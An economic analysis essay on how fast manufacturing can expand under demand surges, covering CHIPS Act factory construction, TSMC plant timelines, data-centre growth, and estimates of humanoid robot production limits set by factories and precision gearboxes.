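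Investment rose sharply in the types of equipment that gained most from the tax break, while market prices rose little, if at all. House and Shapiro estimate that the elasticity of supply is between 6 and 14, so a tax break worth 2% of the price would raise investment by 12% to 28%.

They calculated this elasticity without using the market price. A company buying something that will last for decades hardly cares whether it arrives this year or next, so it will hurry to catch a temporary subsidy unless the cost of investing rises by nearly as much as the subsidy. In theory, the cost rises by that much however elastic supply is, so a price rise after a temporary tax break is not evidence of inelastic supply. The change in quantity is enough to estimate the elasticity.

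In the theory, some cost must rise, but prices hardly moved. House and Shapiro suggest that the price data were too noisy to show an increase, or that buyers bore the cost within their own businesses, for example through disruption while installing the machines. The tax break followed the 2001 recession, when many manufacturers had idle capacity, so an elasticity of 6 to 14 is a poor guide to what happens when factories are already full.

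House and colleagues later looked at 50 types of equipment and buildings from 1959 to 2009. For each subsidy worth one percentage point of the purchase price, they estimated the following effects:

| | Equipment | Business buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Up 1.8% to 2.0% | Up 0.5% to 1% |
| American production | Up 1.1% to 1.2% | Same as purchases |
| Prices | Little or no change | Clear rise, of uncertain size |

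Goolsbee's result can be reproduced with his original data, but it fades with revised statistics and a longer period. Imports explain much of the difference between equipment and buildings. An American company can buy a machine from Germany or Japan, but a building has to be constructed on site.

These studies mostly support the view that the supply of ordinary machines to a single country is elastic. Goolsbee's finding about backlogs and imports may still be the most useful for understanding the data-centre boom, because makers of large gas turbines have long backlogs in the United States and abroad. None of the studies tested what happens when buyers in many countries want the same machine at once.

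### The factory boom after 2022

In August 2022, Congress passed two laws that offered much larger incentives. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in grants and loans for chip manufacturing and a 25% tax credit for chip plants. The Inflation Reduction Act subsidised makers of batteries, solar panels and other clean-energy products, and many of their customers.

Factory construction tripled in three years. The table combines spending from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Construction Spending* with volumes calculated from the price-adjusted growth rates in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment* series. The last row uses the Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026).

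| Period | Spending, annual rate | Volume after price adjustment (2021 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $82 billion | 100 |
| 2022 | $125 billion | 124 |
| 2023 | $202 billion | 188 |
| 2024 | $244 billion | 220 |
| September 2026 | $170 billion | About 140 |

The 2026 volume is an estimate that assumes construction prices rose by 4% to 5% in 2025 and 5.2% in 2026, in line with figures from the construction analyst Zarenski. The spending figures cover buildings but not production machinery. In a chip plant, the machinery usually costs more than the building.

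Volume rose by 120% between 2021 and 2024, while the two series together imply that prices rose by about a third:

**120% ÷ 33% ≈ 3.6**

General inflation caused part of the price increase. Relative to consumer prices, factory construction became only about 15% more expensive, which would put the elasticity at 8. Neither figure isolates the effect of the subsidies, because material shortages after the pandemic also raised prices. Zarenski puts inflation for all non-residential buildings at 13% in 2022. Even so, builders clearly responded by building much more.

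Even at the peak, factories made up only about 11% of American construction spending, so contractors could bring in workers from other projects, as they later did for data centres.

Construction spending then fell. In September 2026 it was 17% lower than a year earlier, and in October it was the lowest since December 2022, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*. Some decline was inevitable, because a subsidy that persuades companies to build 20 extra plants raises construction only until those plants are finished, even if the policy works perfectly. In Construction Business Owner, the contractors' economist Anirban Basu attributes much of the fall to large CHIPS Act projects winding down.

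### How many became working plants?

Few of the subsidised chip projects have finished, though most were not due to finish by 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that one of the first 40 projects was complete by December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) gives expected completion dates as late as October 2033.

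By July 2026 there were 49 projects. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that by April companies had met every required deadline and the government had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the grants. The deadlines that trigger payment are later than the dates on which companies expect to finish, so a project can meet them and still be behind schedule. Some projects had missed the earlier dates. One company had delayed two projects by two years to add another at a site that could open sooner.

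Intel's six projects no longer have construction milestones. In August 2025 the government took a stake in the company and agreed to count the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs, which Intel could do without producing any more chips.

A *Financial Times* investigation found that 40% of the large projects companies announced in the first year of the two laws had been delayed or paused. These delayed or paused projects were worth $84 billion. Wccftech describes all of them as halted or indefinitely delayed, but the newspaper included delays as short as two months.

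Clean-energy factories had a fairly good record until policy changed. About 80% of active investment was operating or under construction by the third quarter of 2025, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *The State of Clean Energy Manufacturing in Q3 2025* (2025). That figure excludes cancelled projects, which were becoming more common. The research firm Rhodium Group counts $29 billion of cancellations since 2018, $23 billion of it in 2025. Makers of electric cars and their parts were the worst affected.

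Companies cancelled nearly $40 billion of planned investment in U.S. clean energy manufacturing between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, roughly 15% of what they had announced, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New investments continue as policy changes slow U.S. clean energy manufacturing* (2026). The report attributes the cancellations partly to federal policy changes. The Council on Foreign Relations found that investment in clean-technology factories was 34% lower in early 2026 than a year earlier, but still about three times its level before 2021.

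### Waiting for the grants

The CHIPS Act grants probably delayed some of the plants they were supposed to speed up. Congress passed the law in August 2022, but the government didn't announce its first final award until September 2024. A company that expects a large subsidy has good reason to wait until the terms are settled before it commits.

The Congressional Research Service gives several examples. GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, reportedly waited for the law to pass before submitting construction plans for a second plant in New York State. Samsung postponed full production at its plant in Taylor, Texas, partly because of slow funding, according to industry media. TSMC said it delayed its second Arizona plant partly because it was uncertain about its grant.

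A 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the subsidies. This makes the boom harder to date, since some of the 2022 construction may have begun in anticipation of money that Congress had not yet approved.

Customers mattered at least as much as grants. Samsung's grant was about 13% of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas, but Samsung was slow to equip its Taylor plant while it lacked major buyers. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from the plant, which gave Samsung a much stronger reason to finish it. Intel had postponed its first Ohio plant from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, and its chief executive said future spending would depend on customers' commitments.

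### Chip plants in America and Asia

John VerWey, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared 635 chip plants that companies built between 1990 and 2020. He measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production:

| Country | Average time |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| China | 701 days |
| United States | 736 days |

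The American disadvantage in construction time was small over the whole period but grew. In the 2010s, plants took an average of 918 days to build in the United States, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan, a difference of about nine months between the United States and Taiwan. These averages cover very different plants, and only a few American companies were building in that decade.

TSMC's recent projects are a closer comparison. Its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years, from spring 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Its first Japanese plant, in Kumamoto, took about two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024. But Kumamoto makes older, simpler chips, so the ten-month difference probably overstates the advantage of building in Japan.

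The first Arizona delay was mainly due to a shortage of skilled workers. TSMC said in July 2023 that it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing chip-making equipment, and moved the start of production from 2024 to 2025. It planned to bring workers from Taiwan, but local building unions objected. That December, the two sides reportedly agreed on training for local workers and accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. Production began slightly ahead of the revised date.

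TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, also complained in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said some chemicals cost so much more locally that TSMC shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and then sent it to Arizona by lorry. In Taiwan, the company repeatedly builds plants with the same contractors and has many of its suppliers nearby.

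The evidence for what causes delays is strongest for shortages of skilled workers. The Congressional Research Service also links labour shortages to the postponement of Micron's first plant in Clay, New York, from 2028 to 2030. Permits probably matter more than VerWey's figures suggest, because he measures from the start of construction and so leaves out any wait before it. In 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised chip projects from federal environmental review, which removed one source of delay but left state and local permit requirements in place. Suppliers raise the cost of running an Arizona plant, but there is less evidence that they delayed its opening.

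### Did TSMC get faster?

TSMC's second Arizona plant won't take less time than its first, which suggests that inexperience wasn't the main problem. TSMC announced the second plant in December 2022 for production in 2026, then postponed it to 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 the company said it had finished the building, would install machines that year and expected volume production in the second half of 2027, more than four and a half years after first announcing the plant.

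However, this is weak evidence that TSMC learned nothing. The second plant will make more advanced chips than the first, and the company deliberately slowed down while it waited for the grant and for customers. As AI orders grew, it brought the schedule forward by several quarters. This suggests the earlier timetable had some slack that stronger demand could remove.

TSMC's third Arizona plant, started in April 2025, will be a better test because the company now has experienced crews nearby and more demand than it can meet. If the plant reaches volume production by the end of 2027, it will have taken less than three years, and Arizona will have closed most of the gap with Kumamoto.

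### The 2025 write-off for factory buildings

In July 2025, Congress gave companies another reason to build by letting them deduct the whole cost of a new factory building when it opens, instead of over 39 years. Construction must start after 19 January 2025 and before 2029, and the building must open before 2031.

At an interest rate of 7%, deductions spread over 39 years are worth only about 34% of their face value today. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, the benefit of deducting everything immediately is:

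**21% × (1 − 0.34) ≈ 14% of the cost of the building**

At 5% interest it would be about 12%. This is a large incentive for a warehouse-like factory but a much smaller one for a chip plant, where most of the money goes on machines.

If the estimates by House and colleagues for business buildings apply, a subsidy of 12 to 14 points should raise construction by 6% to 14% and also raise building prices. No such effect was visible by autumn 2026, when factory spending was still falling. The write-off may have prevented a larger fall, and many companies may still be planning because they have until the end of 2028 to start building. A rush of projects just before the deadline would fit House and Shapiro's theory of temporary tax breaks.

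The same law's effect is also hard to measure because it changed several incentives at once. It raised the tax credit to 35% for chip plants that begin construction before the end of 2026. It also withdrew support for clean energy, including the tax credit for electric car buyers, which made some planned battery factories less attractive. Meanwhile, new tariffs raised the cost of materials and imported machinery.

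### Why data centres kept growing

Spending on data-centre construction kept rising rapidly as factory construction fell. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that it reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October 2026, after growing by at least 8% in each of the previous five months. Some of the same contractors and electricians work on both kinds of project, so a general shortage of construction capacity can't explain the difference.

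Expected profit explains most of the difference between data-centre and factory expansion. Data-centre developers had tenants who signed leases years ahead, while many factory owners had a subsidy but no guaranteed customers. An American chip plant often serves buyers whom the company could supply from Taiwan or South Korea instead, and much of the subsidy only makes up for higher American costs. Battery makers depended on sales of electric cars, which depended partly on tax credits that Congress could withdraw. Many investors pulled out when those credits ended.

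The factories that went ahead took so long because their production processes are harder to get running. The computers in a data centre arrive ready to run, and most of the remaining work is connecting power and cooling, whereas a chip plant needs months of adjustment after its machines are in place. The Kumamoto plant had willing customers and generous Japanese subsidies but took nearly three years, compared with 18 to 24 months for an ordinary data-centre shell.

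The two explanations also reinforce each other. As with turbine factories, the longer a chip plant takes to open, the longer demand has to last. Subsidies can lower the cost of building the plant, but they don't create demand for its chips.

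## How fast could robot production grow after a surge in demand?

Many of the factories built with subsidies after 2022 had no guarantee of customers. Factories making robots that could do most manual work would not have that problem, because billions of people do physical jobs and a capable robot might cost much less than their wages. In an April 2026 Epoch AI study, Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly manufacturers could increase production if such robots appeared while human managers and workers still ran the factories. Robots might later speed up their own production, but people would first have to build many of them.

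### Robot production before any surge

Denain and Rivière's estimates of output in 2025 vary enormously by type. The doubling times come from growth between 2022 and 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
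| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million in 2031, not far below the number of cars the world makes in a year. Denain and Rivière doubt this trend will continue. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because few of the machines can do useful work.

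The trend nearly held in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots that year, about three times the 2025 figure, which gives a doubling time of roughly seven months. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that they had shipped over 38,000 by the end of September.

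Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to over 40,000. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives the lower figure, and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes the higher one from a Chinese industry body. The counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid.

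The buyers had not changed much either. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, which together made up about 4,000 robots.

Demand was the main limit on humanoid production in 2025 and 2026, at least for some makers. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics expected to ship "hundreds" of robots in 2025 from an Oregon factory that could build over 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière treat the 10,000 figure as a target that Agility has yet to prove it can meet, but even a tenth of that would have been more than the company could sell. Growth in those years is therefore weak evidence of how fast factories could expand if demand surged.

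Four-legged robots are a better guide, because companies buy them for inspection and security, and Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than the American pioneer, Boston Dynamics.

### Earlier surges in demand

Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product, and compared yearly output growth before and after the surge. A figure of 2.8 means that output multiplied by 2.8 each year. The last column shows growth after the surge divided by growth before it.

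| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

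Denain and Rivière conclude from these cases that a surge speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. The ratios run from 1.2 to 4.7, so this range leaves out the fastest and slowest cases. Leaving out rubber is reasonable because the country was starting an industry almost from nothing, but it's harder to justify leaving out drones, which Denain and Rivière mention as a comparable case. The drone figures also look wrong for attack drones. Ukraine went from small workshops to making over two million attack drones a year, which must have been much faster growth than 1.32 times a year, so the row almost certainly describes drones of all kinds.

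To apply the ratios to humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year and output is doubling every nine months. A nine-month doubling time is growth of 2.5 times a year, so the calculation for three years of faster growth is:

**Low: 200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year**

**High: 200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million a year**

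They round this to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The starting point looks sound. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about 64,000. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach a little over 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

The high figure would require production to grow 5.5-fold each year, which none of the six industries achieved. It is risky to multiply an already fast trend by a ratio taken mostly from slow-growing industries, and four of the six had been growing by 25% a year or less before their surges. A more cautious method assumes that humanoid production would grow only as fast as those industries did after their surges. After three years, annual production would reach about 460,000 humanoids at the drones' growth rate, 4.4 million at the fighter planes' rate, and 20 million at the synthetic rubber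 rate. At the median rate, about 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 2.6 million.

American tank production is the best argument for the higher estimates, because it was already growing as fast as humanoid production might be in 2027 and then grew faster. But its average growth rate is a poor guide to growth from 200,000 robots, because it starts from only about 330 tanks in 1940. American factories built roughly 4,000 tanks in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943. Output multiplied by an average of 4.47 a year, but it rose twelvefold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and by less than a fifth in 1943. Growth slowed in 1943 partly because the army needed fewer tanks than it had planned for.

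### What the list of cases leaves out

People remember the products that factories managed to make in wartime, so a list of famous successes is unlikely to include an industry that met a surge in demand with higher prices and a longer queue. The average speed-up among the successes must therefore be higher than the average across all surges. A forecaster who doesn't know whether robots will be a success should use the average across all surges.

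The data-centre boom offers two slower cases. Memory makers expected to ship about 20% more in 2026, even though contract prices nearly doubled in one quarter. GE Vernova plans to increase turbine production from 20 to 30 GW a year by 2030, or by about 11% a year. Adding these two cases to the six wartime ones lowers the median annual growth factor from 2.4 to 1.8, which reduces the estimate for humanoids from 2.6 million to 1.2 million. Adding two slow cases is as selective as using six fast ones, but the change shows how much the estimate depends on which cases are chosen.

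Some of the listed cases were also only partly successful. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 but had delivered about half by then. Japan had cut off nearly all of America's natural rubber supply by April 1942. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up, even with government money and wartime urgency, and *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* argues that the shortage in the meantime hurt industry and the armed forces.

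Governments at war can also order a car company to make tanks, whereas a robot maker would have to pay for the factory, and people would still want cars. But robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would have a much stronger reason to fund them. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

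### Did wartime pressure make factories more productive?

Output can grow faster than new factories open if factories learn to get more from the same workers and machines when demand surges. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that this happened in American aircraft plants. From early 1942 to the wartime peak, the number of planes produced grew by a factor of about 3.5, while hours worked and factory floor space each grew by a factor of about 2.5, so productivity rose by around 40%.

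Earlier studies had found similar gains and credited them to experience. But the government gave more orders to plants that it expected to deliver, so plants may have gained experience because they were productive, rather than become productive through experience. To address this, Ilzetzki used changes in demand that came from military strategy. When the air force wanted more bombers, every bomber plant tended to get more orders for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. He therefore predicted the demand on each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of plane.

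On average, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants already running close to their limits. Those plants were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with assembly lines. They also subcontracted more work and did more to reduce absenteeism and quitting.

Taken literally, Ilzetzki's estimate means that doubling demand would raise productivity by about 26%:

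**2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26**

A plant that doubled its output would still need almost 60% more workers and floor space, so robot makers would have to build factories even with the gain in productivity.

The economic historian Alexander Field reaches the opposite conclusion about American manufacturing as a whole. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that productivity fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in total, and was still about 9% below its 1941 level in 1948. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) attributes the fall to the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, and to shortages that left factories idle and led managers to hoard materials.

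Field gives the example of a factory that switches from making B-24 bombers to making the larger B-29. The cost of each B-24 falls as workers gain experience. The first B-29s are very expensive, and then their cost falls too. Costs are falling almost all the time, yet the factory may end up less productive than it began, because much of what the workers have learned no longer applies after each change of model.

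His estimates depend on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much but could carry more bombs further, and there was no market price to show how much better it was. The economist Robert Gordon, among others, still doubts that productivity fell. The comparison between 1941 and 1948 is more reliable than the wartime figures because factories were mostly making ordinary goods in both years.

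Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Ilzetzki compares production lines in the same month, so a shortage that slowed all of them equally would not affect his result. Aircraft plants also had priority for workers and materials that other factories had to do without. Robot makers could probably expect similar gains while they kept making the same model and could outbid other buyers for parts. They would lose some of those gains whenever they redesigned the robot, and humanoid designs are changing fast. The robots Tesla was making in the autumn of 2026 were not the version it intended to sell.

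### New factories and converted car plants

Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Their main example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a similar factory takes two years or more.

Western companies could save time by converting car plants to make robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that a conversion would take 6 to 10 months. They cite a Ford plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But Ford was still making petrol cars there in late 2025, so the switch was probably only planned when they wrote.

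Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, has since provided a better test. Tesla stopped making two car models there in early May 2026 and removed their production lines in 46 days. By 21 October, less than six months after the last car, it had made the first production-quality units of its Optimus humanoid on the new lines. Most of the equipment to make up to a million robots a year was already in place, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

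Getting the line to full speed will take much longer than converting it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hopes to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be about 20 months after car production stopped, and the conversion would have taken only a third of that time.

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) describes fragile hands, parts that didn't line up during assembly and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality in large volumes. Tesla still had to sort out about 10,000 parts and production items, and its supply of magnets from China was restricted. Carmakers can buy seats and brakes from existing suppliers, but Musk told Tesla investors that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, so the company had to create one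 or make the parts itself.

Tesla also has a poor record of meeting its targets. It planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. It was making a few dozen a week in the spring of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Even if it reached its goal of 1,000 a week by December, it would finish the year far below 50,000.

### How many workers would the factories need?

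Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would cover about 110 million square feet, based on a discounted version of Agility's target for its Oregon factory. They compare this to 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Construction would need 40,000 people, at 2,000 per plant. They expect another 40,000 to 120,000 to run the factories, based on the staffing of battery and car plants.

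The second number is probably much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At the same density, the larger factories would need:

**500 × 110 million ÷ 70,000 ≈ 790,000 workers**

Denain and Rivière acknowledge that Agility's staffing implies a figure above their range, and point out that large factories need fewer people per robot. But the figure is more than six times the top of their range. Their own estimate requires each worker to make between 80 and 250 humanoids a year, while a typical car plant makes perhaps 50 cars per worker. At 50 robots per worker, the factories would need 200,000 people.

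The construction estimate may also be low, since more than 6,000 people were working on the Abilene data centre at one time. None of this would stop China, which has over 100 million manufacturing workers. In the United States, 790,000 people would be about 6% of all factory workers, and parts suppliers would have to hire too.

### Precision gearboxes

An electric motor spins fast but with little force. A robot's joint needs to turn slowly with more force, so engineers put a gearbox, called a reducer, between the motor and the joint. Robots need unusually precise reducers because a little looseness at the shoulder becomes a large error at the hand. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them.

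Denain and Rivière compared the number of each part that the world makes with the number in a fairly simple humanoid. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would cause no shortage. Gearboxes would run out much sooner. The calculation for planetary gearboxes, which go in heavily loaded joints such as the hips, is:

**3 million made each year ÷ 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids a year**

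Cycloidal gearboxes, common in elbows, give the same limit. Strain wave gears, which are compact enough for wrists, allow twice as many robots.

| Gearbox | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025 but only half of what Tesla's Fremont line could eventually make. It's a theoretical maximum because it assumes that humanoid makers get all the gearboxes. Most robotic arms have about six joints, so the 570,000 arms made in 2025 probably used more than 3 million precision gearboxes. Humanoid makers could outbid arm makers, but the arms help build cars, electronics and other robots.

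More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière think that such hands could triple the number of gearboxes per robot. If all the extra gearboxes were strain wave gears, the limit would fall to about 210,000 humanoids a year. Even that figure might be too high, because finger joints need much smaller gears than existing factories make. But a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse can use a simple gripper, and better software has often made up for clumsy hardware.

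### How fast could gearbox makers expand?

Gearbox production should be easier to expand than chip production, because gearboxes need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Chinese companies have entered a market that Japanese firms used to dominate, and they invest aggressively and accept lower profits. *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Tesla is also working with Taiwanese companies on strain wave gears and complete joints.

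Based on existing expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to reach at least twice its current level by 2028 and four times by 2030. They think a surge in demand could plausibly raise it to 10 to 30 times the current level, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If output had already doubled when the surge came at the end of 2027, it would have to multiply by 1.7 each year for three years to reach 10 times the current level, the same rate as for artillery shells. To reach 30 times, it would have to multiply by 2.5 each year, almost the rate for American fighter planes.

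Gearboxes are the scarcest part, but other parts could also limit production. The world currently makes enough torque sensors and precise position sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, enough roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for 4.5 million. These estimates are probably low because public data is scarce. Still, making 10 million humanoids would mean expanding several industries at once, and a delay in any of them would delay robot production.

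### How many humanoids by the end of 2030?

Denain and Rivière reach a lower estimate than their wartime comparisons gave when they account for both factories and parts. They expect manufacturers to spend most of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusually good luck with gearboxes and probably very simple robots.

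For comparison, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 robots in 2030 under ordinary assumptions about demand. A large improvement in robots' abilities would therefore raise output to between 3 and 20 times that forecast.

There is a problem with these numbers, because Denain and Rivière also expect 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year, and quadrupeds use the same gearboxes. Their figures imply four planetary gearboxes in each one. Adding the two together:

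| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 6 gearboxes each | 5 million | 10 million |
| Quadrupeds, 4 gearboxes each | 8 million | 15 million |
| Planetary gearboxes needed | 62 million | 120 million |
| Multiple of current output | 21 | 40 |

Denain and Rivière thought that gearbox output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for the low end of both the humanoid and quadruped estimates but not the high end. Even the rates they call clearly achievable, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids and 2 to 5 million quadrupeds, would together take 6 to 13 times the current output of planetary gearboxes, well above the fourfold growth already planned. Humanoid makers would probably outbid quadruped makers, since a robot that replaces a worker is worth more than one that patrols a fence. Cheap quadrupeds could also use less precise gears. But a forecast for humanoids alone should be closer to 5 million than 10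 million unless quadruped makers do without planetary gearboxes.

### Todd's estimate from car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets a number about a hundred times larger. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, starts from the weight of all the cars the world makes and assumes that converted factories could produce half that weight in robots:

**90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year**

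Todd suggests that converting car factories might allow companies to reach about a billion robots in under five years, given that car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know about manufacturing to check it. Without car factories, he calculates that going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years, even if output doubled every year.

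Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel and glass, while an 80 kg humanoid contains dozens of motors, gears and sensors. Denain and Rivière found that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot of floor space each year, and that a humanoid factory might make 0.09 robots. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A mature factory might make more robots per square foot, because they are much smaller than cars, but reaching Todd's estimate would require ten times more.

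Parts are a bigger obstacle. Making 840 million humanoids a year, each with six planetary gearboxes, would require about 5 billion gearboxes a year, or 1,700 times current output. A reader of Todd's post similarly argued that the main constraint on a large factory is the flow of parts from the layers of suppliers around it. The reader also expected humanoids to take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production, which already looks too pessimistic because Chinese companies shipped tens of thousands in 2026.

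Converting all car factories would also leave the world without new cars. If companies converted a tenth of them, they could make 8 million humanoids a year by the floor-space method, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Car plants could therefore provide enough buildings for a rapid expansion. Todd is right that using them would save time, but robot makers would still need a supply of gearboxes.

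### Comparing robots with data centres

Evidence from data centres supports Denain and Rivière's assumption that output would hardly rise in the first year after a surge. American data centre completions stayed roughly flat in 2026 and may double in 2027. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, which suggests that a determined Western company could build a new factory in less than two years. But a factory may need more time after construction to start producing at scale, because its production line has to be made to work. Tesla's difficulties at Fremont began after the building was ready, whereas the computers at Colossus arrived ready to use.

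Suppliers in the data-centre boom expanded much more slowly than Denain and Rivière expect gearbox makers to. GE Vernova plans to make 50% more turbines by 2030, and ASML was expected to make a little over 40% more of its most advanced lithography machines. The supply of AI chips grew much faster, but largely because designs improved and chipmakers shifted production from phones and computers. Gearbox makers could shift production from robotic arms only once, and a better design doesn't let one gearbox replace two.

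Denain and Rivière also assume that capital would hardly be a constraint. Turbine and chip makers had plenty of money too, but they held back because they doubted future demand. Gearbox makers might be just as wary of expanding to supply a robot that looked impressive in demonstrations, especially after years of broken promises about humanoids. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* even lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI's own growth might depart from its trend.

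Hesitation by suppliers would greatly reduce output over such a short period. To go from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, production would have to multiply by 2.9 to 3.7 each year. If suppliers waited one year before expanding, the same growth rate would bring production to only 1.7 to 2.7 million a year by the end of 2030.

Chinese suppliers may be less cautious. Solar and battery makers in China built factories well ahead of demand, accepting low profits or losses, and gearbox makers seem to be doing the same. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, the country's factories installed more industrial robots over five years than the rest of the world combined, so the gearbox makers have a large domestic market to fall back on. Chinese companies made about 97% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026. If Americans suddenly wanted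 millions of robots, importing them would probably be the fastest way to get them, as it was with transformers, provided both governments allowed the trade.

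## How fast could automated factories multiply?

Denain and Rivière assumed that people would keep running the factories that make robots. If robots could run those factories, build new ones and make the machines inside them, growth would no longer depend on how many people manufacturers could hire. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then robots to replace those workers, and eventually very small machines to build things far faster than any factory can.

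### AI directing human workers

Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do and advise them in real time, while other AI systems reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The very best workers in mostly manual jobs produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
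| Better-run firms | 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People switch to physical work after AI takes over their office jobs |

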